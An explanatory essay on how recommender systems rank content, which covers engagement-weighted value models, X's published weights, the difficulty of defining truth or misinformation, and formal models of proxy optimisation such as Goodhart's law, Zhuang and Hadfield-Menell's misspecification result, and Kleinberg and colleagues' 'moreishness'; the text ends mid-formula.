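# Can machine learning optimise for truth in media? Objectives, proxies and contested measures of quality

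## What does a ranking system optimise?

A ranking system, or recommender system, is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees in a social media feed, a search page or a news app. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Google News and X (formerly Twitter) all use one. People publish far more than anyone could read, so these platforms have to choose what to show first. Newspaper editors choose by hand, once for all their readers, while a ranking system chooses for each user separately, many times a day. It does this with machine learning, which finds patterns in records of past behaviour and uses them to predict what a user will do next.

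Those records are mostly of engagement, meaning anything a user does with an item that the platform can log, such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing or viewing it for a length of time. Engagement is a proxy, something a company measures and optimises in place of what it wants. Optimisation happens in more than one place in the system, and where it happens partly determines whether machine learning could favour true and informative media instead.

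### From the pool to the page

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides the recommendation process into moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. On a large platform that can still leave billions of items, too many to examine closely for every visit, so candidate generation quickly narrows them down using little computation. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs the common design from company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents, and reports that around 500 items remain after this step. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) gives a figure nearer 1,700 for X.

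Some candidates are new posts from accounts the user follows. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code describes how the system finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. One model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

Next, a larger model estimates the probability that this user will like each candidate, comment on it, share it and so on. Engineers train the model on past engagement to bring its predictions closer to what users did. The most important inputs are often mundane, such as how often this user has engaged with similar items and how often other users have engaged with this one (Cunningham, 2023, *Ranking by Engagement*).

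A formula called the value model combines the dozen probabilities for each item into one score, and the system sorts items by that score. Re-ranking then adjusts the sorted list, usually for variety, since the top ten items might otherwise all concern the same political row. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalises successive posts from one account.

### A worked example

Thorburn and colleagues made up a small value model to show the usual structure, and Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, prints it with all its weights:

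Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected dwell time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P stands for a predicted probability, and dwell time is how long the user spends looking at the item. The last three terms estimate what the item is, while the others estimate what the user will do. In an invented example, post A is a bit more likely than post B to get a like, but post B is much more likely to start an argument in the comments and is also more likely to be poor journalism.

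| Term | Weight | A: prediction | A: points | B: prediction | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| *Engagement terms only* | | | *2.26* | | *3.13* |
| Fake account | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.20 | −1.40 |
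| Clickbait | −10 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| *Full score* | | | *1.71* | | *1.23* |

B ranks first on engagement alone, but the penalties put A ahead. If the designer had set the penalty for low-quality news at 3 instead of 7, B would lead by 2.03 to 1.91. Doubling the weight on shares to 20 would also put B narrowly ahead. The order depends on these weights, which the designer chose. Changing them leaves the predictions the same, so better machine learning could not determine which order is right.

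Thorburn and colleagues describe several ways to choose the weights. A platform can favour one kind of engagement (watch time at YouTube), set different weights for different users, or let an algorithm search for the weights that best serve an overriding metric such as retention, the tendency of users to keep coming back. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that a workshop with staff from seven large platforms found no consensus on how to do this search. A good deal is left to judgement, because experiments can cover only a small part of the possible combinations, and ordinary usage data, though plentiful, have a selection problem: people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways that no statistical correction credibly removes.

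### Weights in use at X

In March 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the formula wasn't in the released code. Staff adjusted it so often that they stored it separately. The code that X released in 2025 had the same gap. Bekavac and Mayer found thirty ranking weights in it, all with a default value of 0.0, so an outsider could see which reactions the system predicted but not which ones it rewarded.

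X published working values for user actions in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report in the Russian technology press, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link to send elsewhere. It also lists −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post.

X's weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. Many readers missed this, divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code to correct this. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. If a viewer has a 5% chance of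 liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like term adds 0.025 and the report term subtracts about 0.012.

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, X raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people whom the viewer follows and who follow the viewer back. This favours friends' posts that the viewer seems likely to answer and does little for their other posts. X then adjusts the summed scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third about 44%, while posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75%.

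X's sum includes about sixty predictions of what the viewer will do. None of the published terms estimates whether the post is true. X judges content in a separate visibility system, which can put a warning in front of a post or drop it if it carries a label such as spam or hate speech. The illustrative formula subtracts points for bad content, but X mostly relies on this separate system. Outsiders can inspect only part of it. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* notes that X withheld the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

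### Four levels of "maximise"

People often say that a platform maximises clicks, or watch time, or profit. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which such a statement could be true:

- **Company goal.** The aggregate numbers that leadership watches, such as revenue or daily active users (how many people open the app on a given day).
- **Team goal.** What a team's changes achieved over six to twelve months. The team measures this against a holdout, a random group of users whom it keeps on the older version.
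- **Launch test.** The results of an experiment, typically one or two weeks long, that inform whether a single change goes live. Clicks and impressions (views of items) are typical measures.
- **Ranking formula.** The predicted probabilities in the value model.

Each of these is a proxy for the one above it, and a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people optimise for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. A change can also improve results at one level and worsen them at another. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to ranking by a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. If YouTube had counted only clicks in its launch test, it would have rejected a change that served its goal.

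This doesn't happen very often, if industry staff are right. For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who mostly agreed that short and long experiments point in the same direction. At Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of 200 tests.

Changes to content-quality signals are among the main exceptions, which is a problem for anyone interested in truth. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the formula for a random group of users, and the biggest effects came from removing those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. These users were more active than everyone else after a month, with about 0.4% more impressions, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch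 time was down 0.5% at three weeks but above the holdout group's at three months. Clickbait and trashy videos aren't necessarily false, so these results don't show that demoting false items would also increase activity in the long run. They do show that a two-week test of this kind of change can give the wrong sign for the long-term effect.

### What there is to measure

Cunningham and colleagues also sort the available signals into six kinds.

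| Signal | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether a user keeps choosing the platform | Daily active users, number of sessions |
| Engagement | A user's action on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Quality score | How good or bad an item is, whoever views it | Spam score, informativeness score |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one item | "Is this item informative?" |
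| User-level survey | A user's answer about the platform or their own attitudes | Satisfaction, well-being |
| User control | A setting that changes what the user sees later | Follow, block, "see less like this" |

Companies want retention most, but no single post has a retention rate. People stay or leave after seeing thousands of posts, and a company can only infer from experiments how much a type of item contributed. User-level surveys have the same problem. The other four kinds attach to particular items or accounts, so a formula can use them, but platforms have far more data on some than on others. They collect engagement data constantly and without paying for it. On most platforms, at most a few per cent of users use any control other than following accounts. Item-level surveys reach a small random sample, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. Quality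 scores come from paid raters, from classifiers trained on the raters' labels, or from hand-written rules, and in each case somebody first has to define what a good item is.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

Companies rank by engagement because they think it brings people back. Cunningham argues that company leaders treat engagement as a means to that end and would give up a substantial amount of it for more daily users. In the experiments Cunningham describes, engagement-ranked feeds typically raise long-run daily use by 1–9% and time on the platform by 10–99%, compared with chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first.

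Cunningham and colleagues collect the public evidence on how chronological feeds affect use. In a 2018 experiment, Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed. Their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In 2020, similar feeds cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users that Twitter had kept on a chronological timeline since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

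These effects are large by industry standards, but it isn't clear how much of them comes from engagement prediction. The "chronological" feeds were always compared with the full production ranking, which contains many other terms, and they usually kept some quality filters and variety rules. The published figures also cover time spent and posts seen, not retention, and the Facebook results don't include daily users. The evidence on retention is mostly what platform staff said at the workshop. Several of their companies keep groups of users on chronological feeds long term, and the staff reported that these users come back substantially less, even after months or years.

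*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a seven-week field experiment on X. Moving people from the chronological to the curated feed raised their engagement, but moving people the other way had no comparable effect, perhaps because they kept following accounts they had found through the curated feed. If so, a chronological feed still reflects the earlier ranking to some extent, and experiments that switch people to it may understate the ranking's effect.

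Some kinds of engagement seem to be better than others at predicting whether users return. Workshop participants thought that actions showing effort and intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking an item, were better signs than a short comment or a glance. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in usage logs. Saving items and exploring in depth were associated with retention, while high-volume shallow browsing was often a misleading sign of it. The study is observational, so the pattern may only reflect that keen users do more of everything, including returning.

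Platforms also want engagement because users read each other's replies. Cunningham thinks platforms will accept slightly lower retention among the users in an experiment to get more engagement, since replies and likes make the site more valuable to everyone else.

### Four things "truth" could mean

A platform that wanted to add truth to its value model would have to decide what the new term measured. For example, a local news site that often makes stories up might correctly report that burglaries in a town rose by a tenth last year.

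The story is accurate, but its source is unreliable, so a formula that scores publishers would push it down. Its effect on belief accuracy (how close a reader's beliefs are to the facts) depends on the reader. Someone who thought burglaries had doubled ends up nearer the truth, but someone who has seen thirty accurate burglary stories this week, and nothing about a long decline before last year, may end up further from it. The story's effect on society is separate, and includes any effect on the town's next budget and on neighbours who never saw the story.

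Accuracy and reliability fit existing ranking systems fairly well, because both can be expressed as quality scores that are the same for every viewer. Facebook, for example, has used third-party misinformation labels for items and a measure of organic traffic for websites. The accuracy of a reader's beliefs depends on both the reader and the item, and often on everything else in the feed. Effects on society arise across many viewings and may take years to appear. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) suggests that having informed users may be a value for society as well as for the users themselves, and notes that individual values often operate on a shorter timescale than societal ones.

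They also point out that a rule against promoting false information gives a news recommender no guidance on what to select. A feed of only correct football results would satisfy the rule.

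## Why does media quality have no precise objective?

Machine learning works best when a goal is exact enough for a computer to check each attempt. In chess, the rules determine who has won. In mathematics, a program can check a proof written in a language such as Lean, accepting it only if every step follows from the ones before. An AI system can then make thousands of attempts without a mathematician having to read the failures, which partly explains why AI advanced so fast in mathematics in 2026. On October 18, for instance, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean followed a day later, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

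Nobody knows how to write such a checker for a news feed, partly because a feed's effects are hard to measure. People might agree that a feed shouldn't leave its readers with false beliefs about vaccines, for example, but have no easy way to find out whether it does. People also disagree about what a feed should achieve. Complete records of what everyone read, believed and did afterwards would solve the measurement problem, but people who want different things from the news would still disagree.

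### Items without a verdict

A ranking system often has to place an item within minutes of publication, before anyone knows whether it's true. In early 2021 Facebook put a "false information" tag on an article from the British website UnHerd. The article criticised the World Health Organization's Covid investigation for dismissing a laboratory leak as "extremely unlikely". An opinion piece in the NZ Herald objected that Facebook had cited independent fact-checkers even though nobody had established where the virus came from.

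The same piece recalls Donald Trump's confident prediction in May 2020 that a Covid vaccine would be ready by the end of the year. NBC replied in a fact check that, according to experts, he would need a "miracle" to be right. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines that December. Even this doesn't show that the experts misjudged the odds in May, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

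Sometimes the difficulty is in the wording. The technology journalist Jessica Lessin (2016) gives an example in her New York Times op-ed *Facebook Shouldn't Fact-Check*. CNN and other major outlets had reported that the F.B.I. had reopened its investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. According to Lessin, the agency had only begun to look at newly discovered emails to see whether it should reopen the case. Two people could agree on everything the F.B.I. did that week and still disagree about whether it amounted to "reopening" the investigation.

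Later events show whether predictions were right, and later evidence may yet show where the virus came from. These are therefore problems of measurement, though the answer comes too late to use in the ranking. A column arguing that vaccination should be compulsory may also contain facts that someone can check, but its conclusion depends on how much liberty a reader would give up for safety, and no later event will settle that.

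A platform that trains a model on somebody's verdicts also needs a reason to trust them. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* describes a circular problem in which computer scientists must know that the labelling process was reliable to know that the items labelled as misinformation really are misinformation, but must know that the labels are right to know that the process was reliable. Some claims do get settled later, which partly breaks the circle because researchers can score the process on them. But a good record on election results may be weak evidence of how well the same process handles claims that never get settled. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad, in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, complain that misinformation researchers have lacked a reliable method for determining what is true, and often rely on their own judgement or on third parties.

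### True and still misleading

Accuracy would not be a sufficient measure of media quality even if every item were labelled true or false. An accurate feed could still cover only football, and true stories can mislead, as the burglary report might.

In 2021 the Chicago Tribune ran a headline about a "healthy" doctor who had died two weeks after a Covid vaccination. The headline was true, but it encouraged readers to blame the vaccine. If about 1% of adults die in a year, roughly 380 of every million will die in any fortnight, with or without a vaccine. Healthy people die less often, but when a country vaccinates many millions of them, some will die soon afterwards by coincidence. Much of the misleading coverage of such deaths came from reputable outlets, as researchers wrote in Scientific American, so scoring sources for reliability wouldn't have caught it.

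Experts don't fully agree on what to call a headline like this. A feature on the Pulitzer Center's site cites a 2023 survey of 150 misinformation experts, in which more than half agreed or tended to agree that clickbait headlines count as misinformation. That is a majority, but it's a weak basis for labels that a model will treat as correct. A National Academies report likewise concluded that there was no simple way to define misinformation about science, according to an interview in Issues in Science and Technology's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Misinformation?*

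A researcher could partly measure whether the headline misleads by showing it to a random half of a group, asking everyone how risky the vaccine is, and comparing the answers with the facts. But every headline leaves out almost everything, and someone has to decide what readers needed to know before calling a particular omission misleading.

### Which questions matter

The hardest political fights are usually between camps that disagree about which facts are most relevant, rather than between liars and truth-tellers. John York and Hans von Spakovsky of the conservative Heritage Foundation make this point in *"Disinformation" Can Sort Itself Out* (2019). In 2016, a Trump supporter and a Clinton supporter could both have accepted a carefully worded report about the F.B.I. and the emails. They could still have disagreed about whether it deserved the top of the feed for an hour or a week, and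 whether it should come before a comparison of the candidates' health policies. More data about readers wouldn't have settled this. Nearly everyone would put a hurricane warning above a celebrity's haircut, but people disagree about how to rank most political news.

One option is to let each user decide what matters. Facebook's *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016) asked users to imagine looking through thousands of stories a day and choosing the ten most important to them. The company wrote that those ten should be the News Feed, and called the choice "subjective, personal, and unique". This avoids imposing one list of important issues on everybody. However, no user actually looks through thousands of stories, so Facebook has to guess what they would have picked, mostly from engagement. Users may also choose without much thought for anyone else.

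Professional editors don't have an agreed definition of quality that engineers could copy. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, which reports on a workshop held in 2020, describes how the News Quality Initiative tried to get one from panels of journalists and technologists. In the Initiative's analysis of local news, four outlets supplied 85 of 100 articles in the top five of the feed for Des Moines, Iowa. The analysts called for more variety but didn't say how many outlets would be enough. One of the journalists thought the platforms had inherited the profession's confusion about standards and definitions.

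### Readers and bystanders

As with the burglary story, what readers conclude from the Tribune headline depends on what they already believe. Someone who has never thought about how many people die in an ordinary fortnight may conclude that the vaccine kills healthy people. The philosophers James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor stress in *Fake News and Misinformation* that these beliefs keep changing with what people see, and that the kind of content that misleads them changes too. The feed is one cause of these changes, since a reader who has just seen a good explanation of coincidental deaths is harder to mislead with the next headline.

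This is a large measurement problem. Researchers can ask people what they believe before and after reading something, but a ranking system that compares 500 candidates on each visit would need to estimate what that particular reader believes about the subject of every one.

The platform's data contains even less about effects on people other than the user. Suppose that one reader of the Tribune headline cancels a vaccination appointment, catches Covid and infects a neighbour who has no social media account. The platform's log would contain only the reader's click and perhaps a comment. Economists call the neighbour's illness an externality because it affects someone other than the user and the platform whose choices caused it. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of driving directions that send traffic through a quiet neighbourhood, which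 affects residents even if they have never opened the app.

Externalities can also reach people through the press. Lessin points out that publishers changed their articles and business models to get traffic from Facebook, and favoured clicks from Facebook over their core readers. Subscribers who never used Facebook also got the altered newspaper.

The main difficulty with externalities is tracing them. But even with a complete account of the harm, people would still disagree about how much a platform should withhold from a willing reader for the sake of others.

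### Should platforms judge truth?

"We do not want to become the arbiters of truth," Mark Zuckerberg told a congressional hearing in July 2020. *Mark Zuckerberg Is Right* (2020), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, agreed. Writers at the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken the same position in 2019, so it has support on both the left and the right.

Lessin's version has an exception. Facebook should do more about blatant fabrications, such as the story that the pope had endorsed Trump, and could label an item as a suspected fake once enough users had flagged it and it showed other warning signs. Lessin objects to going further. Errors by established organisations are more common than fabrications and a bigger threat, so a serious effort would have Facebook passing judgement on CNN. And if distribution depended on a site-endorsed standard of trustworthiness, Lessin expects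 that publishers would bend to it as they had already bent to get clicks. (The New York Times's public editor, Liz Spayd, thought the paper should have said more about the ties that Lessin and her husband had to Facebook and Zuckerberg, iMediaEthics reports. That doesn't answer the argument.)

The worry about power seems to be the stronger argument, because better measurement wouldn't remove it. A company that could identify every true statement would still choose which ones to promote. The argument from difficulty is weaker. By making an exception, Lessin concedes that a platform can judge some cases, and if reputable outlets make the more harmful errors, that is also a reason for somebody to catch them.

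The philosopher Dan Williams (2022), in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding*, uses demand to explain why many people hold badly mistaken beliefs even though outright falsehoods are a very small part of what most people read. On his account, people want to believe things that flatter their group, but they also want to feel objective, so they need evidence and arguments for what they already prefer. Pundits and media companies compete to supply these in what Williams calls a marketplace of rationalisations. Like defence lawyers, the best suppliers can't ignore reality, so they select and arrange facts to support a conclusion fixed in advance. If this is right, a platform could remove every false item and still carry most of these rationalisations.

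In a podcast, Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), the psychologist Sander van der Linden argues for widening the target to include content that has a kernel of truth but misleads through fallacies or missing context. On that definition, people come across far more misinformation, much of it hyper-partisan. Williams has since argued that scientists can't classify misleading content objectively. A good reason to agree is that whether content misleads depends on readers' beliefs. A writer at the libertarian Cato Institute gives the example of a dispute over the writer's own paper. The critics may find the paper misleading, the writer may find their criticisms misleading, and the usual definition of misinformation could cover both.

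This argument is strong against a classifier that labels articles as misleading or not from their text, but weaker against measuring what articles do to readers. Drugs also affect patients differently, yet a trial can estimate the average effect or compare groups of patients. Experiments could do the same for headlines. People would still disagree about which beliefs to test, and partisans will want to choose questions that embarrass the other side.

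After the 2016 election, Lessin warned in The Information that sorting good information from bad would put Facebook in the impossible position of determining truth. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, replied in *Media in the age of algorithms* that Facebook had already taken on the job of gatekeeper when it began to curate the feed instead of showing a plain timeline, and that it should do the job well.

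O'Reilly wanted Facebook's engineers to look for signals that bring good results to the top without anyone judging individual pages. He opposed Timothy B. Lee's suggestion, made at Vox, that Facebook hire senior editors to judge articles. Google had started by counting each link to a page as a vote, and gave more weight to links from reputable, long-established sites. In 2011 its Panda update demoted "content farms", sites that mass-produce cheap articles to attract search traffic. Matt Cutts, formerly head of Google's web spam team, told O'Reilly that the change reduced revenue enough for Google to disclose it on an earnings call.

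O'Reilly is right that no ordering is neutral, since even a newest-first feed favours people who post often. But deciding what gets attention is different from deciding what is true. A platform can rank posts by friendship or date without taking a view on the origin of Covid. Lessin could therefore accept that Facebook is a gatekeeper and still object to a truth score. Another problem is that signals such as links measure reputation, and CNN had a strong reputation when it made what Lessin considers an error about the F.B.I.

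O'Reilly compares designing a feed to designing an aircraft, but admits that engineers know an aircraft should stay up, go faster and use less fuel, whereas someone still has to say what "good results" means in a feed. The comparison is more helpful for thinking about how to tolerate errors. After metal fatigue brought down several Comets, early British jet airliners, Boeing assumed that its 707 would always contain small cracks and designed it so that they wouldn't spread far enough to destroy it. A feed built on that principle would let some falsehoods in and try to limit their spread. It might then need to judge only the few items that were spreading fast.

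### Who should set the goal?

These arguments tend to mix up what a feed should be optimised for with how to optimise it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed separating the two in *Optimizing the news feed* (2016). People would first decide what to optimise for, which Christiano suggests should be whatever is best for society as a whole, and then look for policies or algorithms that achieve it, with help from machine learning.

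The split makes failures easier to diagnose. If a feed is full of clickbait, the company may have chosen clicks as its goal, in which case it needs a different goal. Or it may have chosen a better goal and predicted it badly, in which case it needs better data or a better model. But Christiano's suggested goal, "best for society", leaves most of the choice open. Sara Watson (2016), in *There is no neutral interface*, listed candidates including civic responsibility, personal relevance, quality, diversity of sources and time well spent. "Best for society" could cover any of these, and it provides no way to weigh them against each other.

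It's also hard to measure quality without making value judgements. Before engineers can optimise a model for a goal, they have to turn that goal into something they can measure repeatedly. Partnership on AI uses the example of timeliness, which could mean less than a day old or less than a week old. Even this seemingly technical choice involves values, because a one-day limit would favour breaking news and push down a long investigation that people were still discussing.

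At present, according to Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, designers notice a problem such as clickbait and define it, workers label examples, and engineers train a model on the labels and use it to adjust the ranking. Problems that the designers and their friends can see tend to get attention first, and the designers' moral views shape the definitions. Stray and colleagues argue that no single definition of value could suit every recommender, because philosophical questions remain unresolved, people disagree politically and contexts differ. They therefore propose involving the people whom the system affects.

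One of its examples is a matching system for a volunteer food delivery service. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff helped build models of their own preferences, including how to trade efficiency against equity. Each model then ranked the options, and the system combined the rankings by Borda count, a voting method that gives more points to higher-ranked options and picks the one with the most points. The researchers who built the system reported that it distributed food better and that participants thought it fairer.

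Voting would be much harder to use for news than for the food service, where everyone involved wanted the food to arrive. Readers of political news often want each other's side to lose, which gives them a reason to vote strategically. Someone would also have to decide who gets a vote. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) counts the people described in a news article among those with a stake in its ranking, and many of them may not use the platform. Even a fair vote couldn't settle questions of fact, such as where a virus came from, though it could reasonably settle how much weight local news should get against national news. The paper calls for users, creators and others to be full co-designers of these systems, and reports that the field still has few examples of how to do this.

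## Why does optimising for engagement pull away from accuracy?

Platforms still rank mostly by engagement while people argue about a better goal. Ranking this way could make feeds less accurate even if everyone at these companies wanted readers to be well informed. This could happen in several ways, some supported by much better evidence than others.

### Selecting on a proxy

Suppose that an item's engagement, E, is the sum of its accuracy, Q, and its sensational appeal, S, which here covers everything else that makes people react:

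E = Q + S

Suppose Q and S each have an average of zero. Q has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1 and S has a standard deviation of 2, so items differ twice as much in sensational appeal as in accuracy. The ranking system receives only E as input and picks the items where E is highest.

How accurate those items are depends on r, the correlation between Q and S. If the two are jointly normal (bell curves with a straight-line relationship), each extra unit of engagement changes expected accuracy by

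Cov(Q, E) / Var(E) = (1 + 2r) / (5 + 4r)

The top of the fraction is how much accuracy and engagement vary together, and the bottom is how much engagement varies in total. The last two columns below give the average accuracy of the selected items, in standard deviations above or below the average item.

| Correlation r | Change in accuracy per unit of E | Top 10% by engagement | Top 1% by engagement |
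|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | +0.78 | +1.19 |
| −0.3 | +0.11 | +0.36 | +0.55 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −0.08 | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| −0.8 | −0.33 | −0.78 | −1.19 |

If accuracy and sensational appeal are unrelated, ranking by engagement still favours accurate items, but inefficiently. The top 1% by engagement have an average accuracy of about 1.2, compared with about 2.7 for the top 1% by accuracy. If accuracy and sensational appeal have a correlation of −0.6, the slope of accuracy on engagement is −0.2/2.6, or about −0.08, so selecting more strictly by engagement lowers average accuracy.

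The slope changes sign at a correlation of −0.5 because the standard deviations of accuracy and sensational appeal are in the ratio 1 to 2. If sensational appeal varied four times as much as accuracy, a correlation below −0.25 would be enough. The example also assumes that accuracy attracts engagement, which is generous because readers often can't tell whether a story is true. If accuracy added nothing to engagement, any negative correlation would make the slope negative.

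Only measurements of real feeds can show whether engagement and accuracy are negatively correlated. A negative correlation is plausible because someone who invents a story can make it as exciting as they like, whereas a reporter has to work with what happened. But some real events, such as earthquakes, are sensational, and plenty of false posts are dull.

This is a simple case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about central banks that used statistics such as the money supply to guide policy. In the example with no correlation between Q and S, engagement is arguably a fair guide to accuracy across all items, with a correlation of 0.45. It is a much worse guide among the items that reach the feed, because they all have high engagement and differ mainly in how they got it.

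Selection can also make accuracy and sensationalism look more opposed than they are. Among items with the same engagement, a more accurate item must be less sensational, since the two add up to the same total. A researcher who studied only popular posts could find that the sensational ones were less accurate, even if there were no such relationship among all posts.

The straight line depends on assuming bell curves. Real engagement is far more lopsided, with a few items getting most of it. If sensational appeal has a long tail like this and accuracy doesn't, the items at the top got there almost entirely through sensational appeal. As selection gets stricter, their expected accuracy moves back towards the average, even when accuracy and sensational appeal are unrelated.

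### What the objective leaves out

Accuracy contributed to the score in that example. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine what happens to things people value when the score leaves them out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world with several attributes that people value, where more of each is better. The designer can list only some of these attributes in the objective, which a machine then improves step by step with limited resources. They prove that, under certain conditions, this eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, whichever attributes the designer lists and however the machine searches.

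As long as some of the resource still goes to an attribute the score omits, the machine can raise its score by shifting that resource to one it includes. Early shifts may be worth making, but because of diminishing returns, each further shift brings people less benefit and does them more harm.

The proof needs every attribute to use up some of the limited resource, and the machine to maximise the objective. For any level of overall value, the states of the world that are both possible and at least that good must also form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Finally, an omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. If it can't, people may still lose, but only by a limited amount.

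Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a feed with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the attributes can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

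As an illustration, if revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the total is 16. If each pair moves together, optimisation first raises the total to 20, when all four are at 5, and anyone who checked then would conclude that the objective was working. But optimisation continues until revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

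Parts of this apply well to feeds. Attention is limited, and X's formula has no term for truth. Diminishing returns also seem plausible, because the fifth video in a row about the same argument is probably worth less to the viewer than the first.

Other parts of the model fit real feeds badly. In the model, accuracy always uses up something that could have gone to engagement, but in a real feed one item can be both more accurate and more engaging than another, so a platform can sometimes improve both at once. A ranking system also chooses among posts that already exist, so it can't make a feed less accurate than its least accurate candidates. Accuracy may therefore be unable to fall as far as the proof needs, at least until writers change what they write.

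Platforms also keep revising their formulas, which is close to one of the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. They show that a designer can make steady improvements by listing the attributes that matter most at the moment, and changing the list before the machine has gone far in optimising for it. This assumes that the machine doesn't waste resources and that the designer can tell which attributes matter most. YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time was a revision of this kind, but YouTube had retention figures to guide it. Accuracy is so hard to measure that a designer could easily be late to notice a fall in it.

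The theorem is therefore a good reason to keep checking what the formula omits, but it isn't evidence that any actual feed has reached the point where further optimisation does harm.

### Impulse and reflection

Engagement is a flawed objective because people sometimes engage with content they don't value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user who does this. The paper assumes that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so its results don't depend on a conflict between users' interests and the platform's profits.

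They compare the user to a party guest who has eaten most of a bowl of potato chips. A kind host who refills the bowl may make things worse if the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine.

In the model, the user views items one after another. Each has an average value v on reflection, and costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time. After each item there is a probability q that the user, on reflection, still wants more. Once they have had enough, further items are worth nothing to them. But each item also has a probability p of catching the user's impulsive side, in which case they go on to the next item regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The expected results of a visit are:

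Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the user wants, and the second covers the part where they would rather have left. Users have a fair idea of how their visits go, and stay away altogether if the net value is negative. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Feed | p | q | Items viewed | Net value |
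|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The bottom two feeds both hold the user for ten items, but a visit is worth 0 on one and 10 on the other. A platform that measures only visit length can't tell them apart. If it keeps testing slightly more moreish content, engagement rises in every test until p passes five-sixths, when the user suddenly quits.

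Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it either is harder to stop consuming or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second is a long series of tutorials where one short video would have been enough.

They also prove a more reassuring result for salad-like content. Suppose that p never exceeds α, and that every item's value lies within β of some common value v₀. Maximising engagement then costs the user at most

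2β × (items viewed in the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

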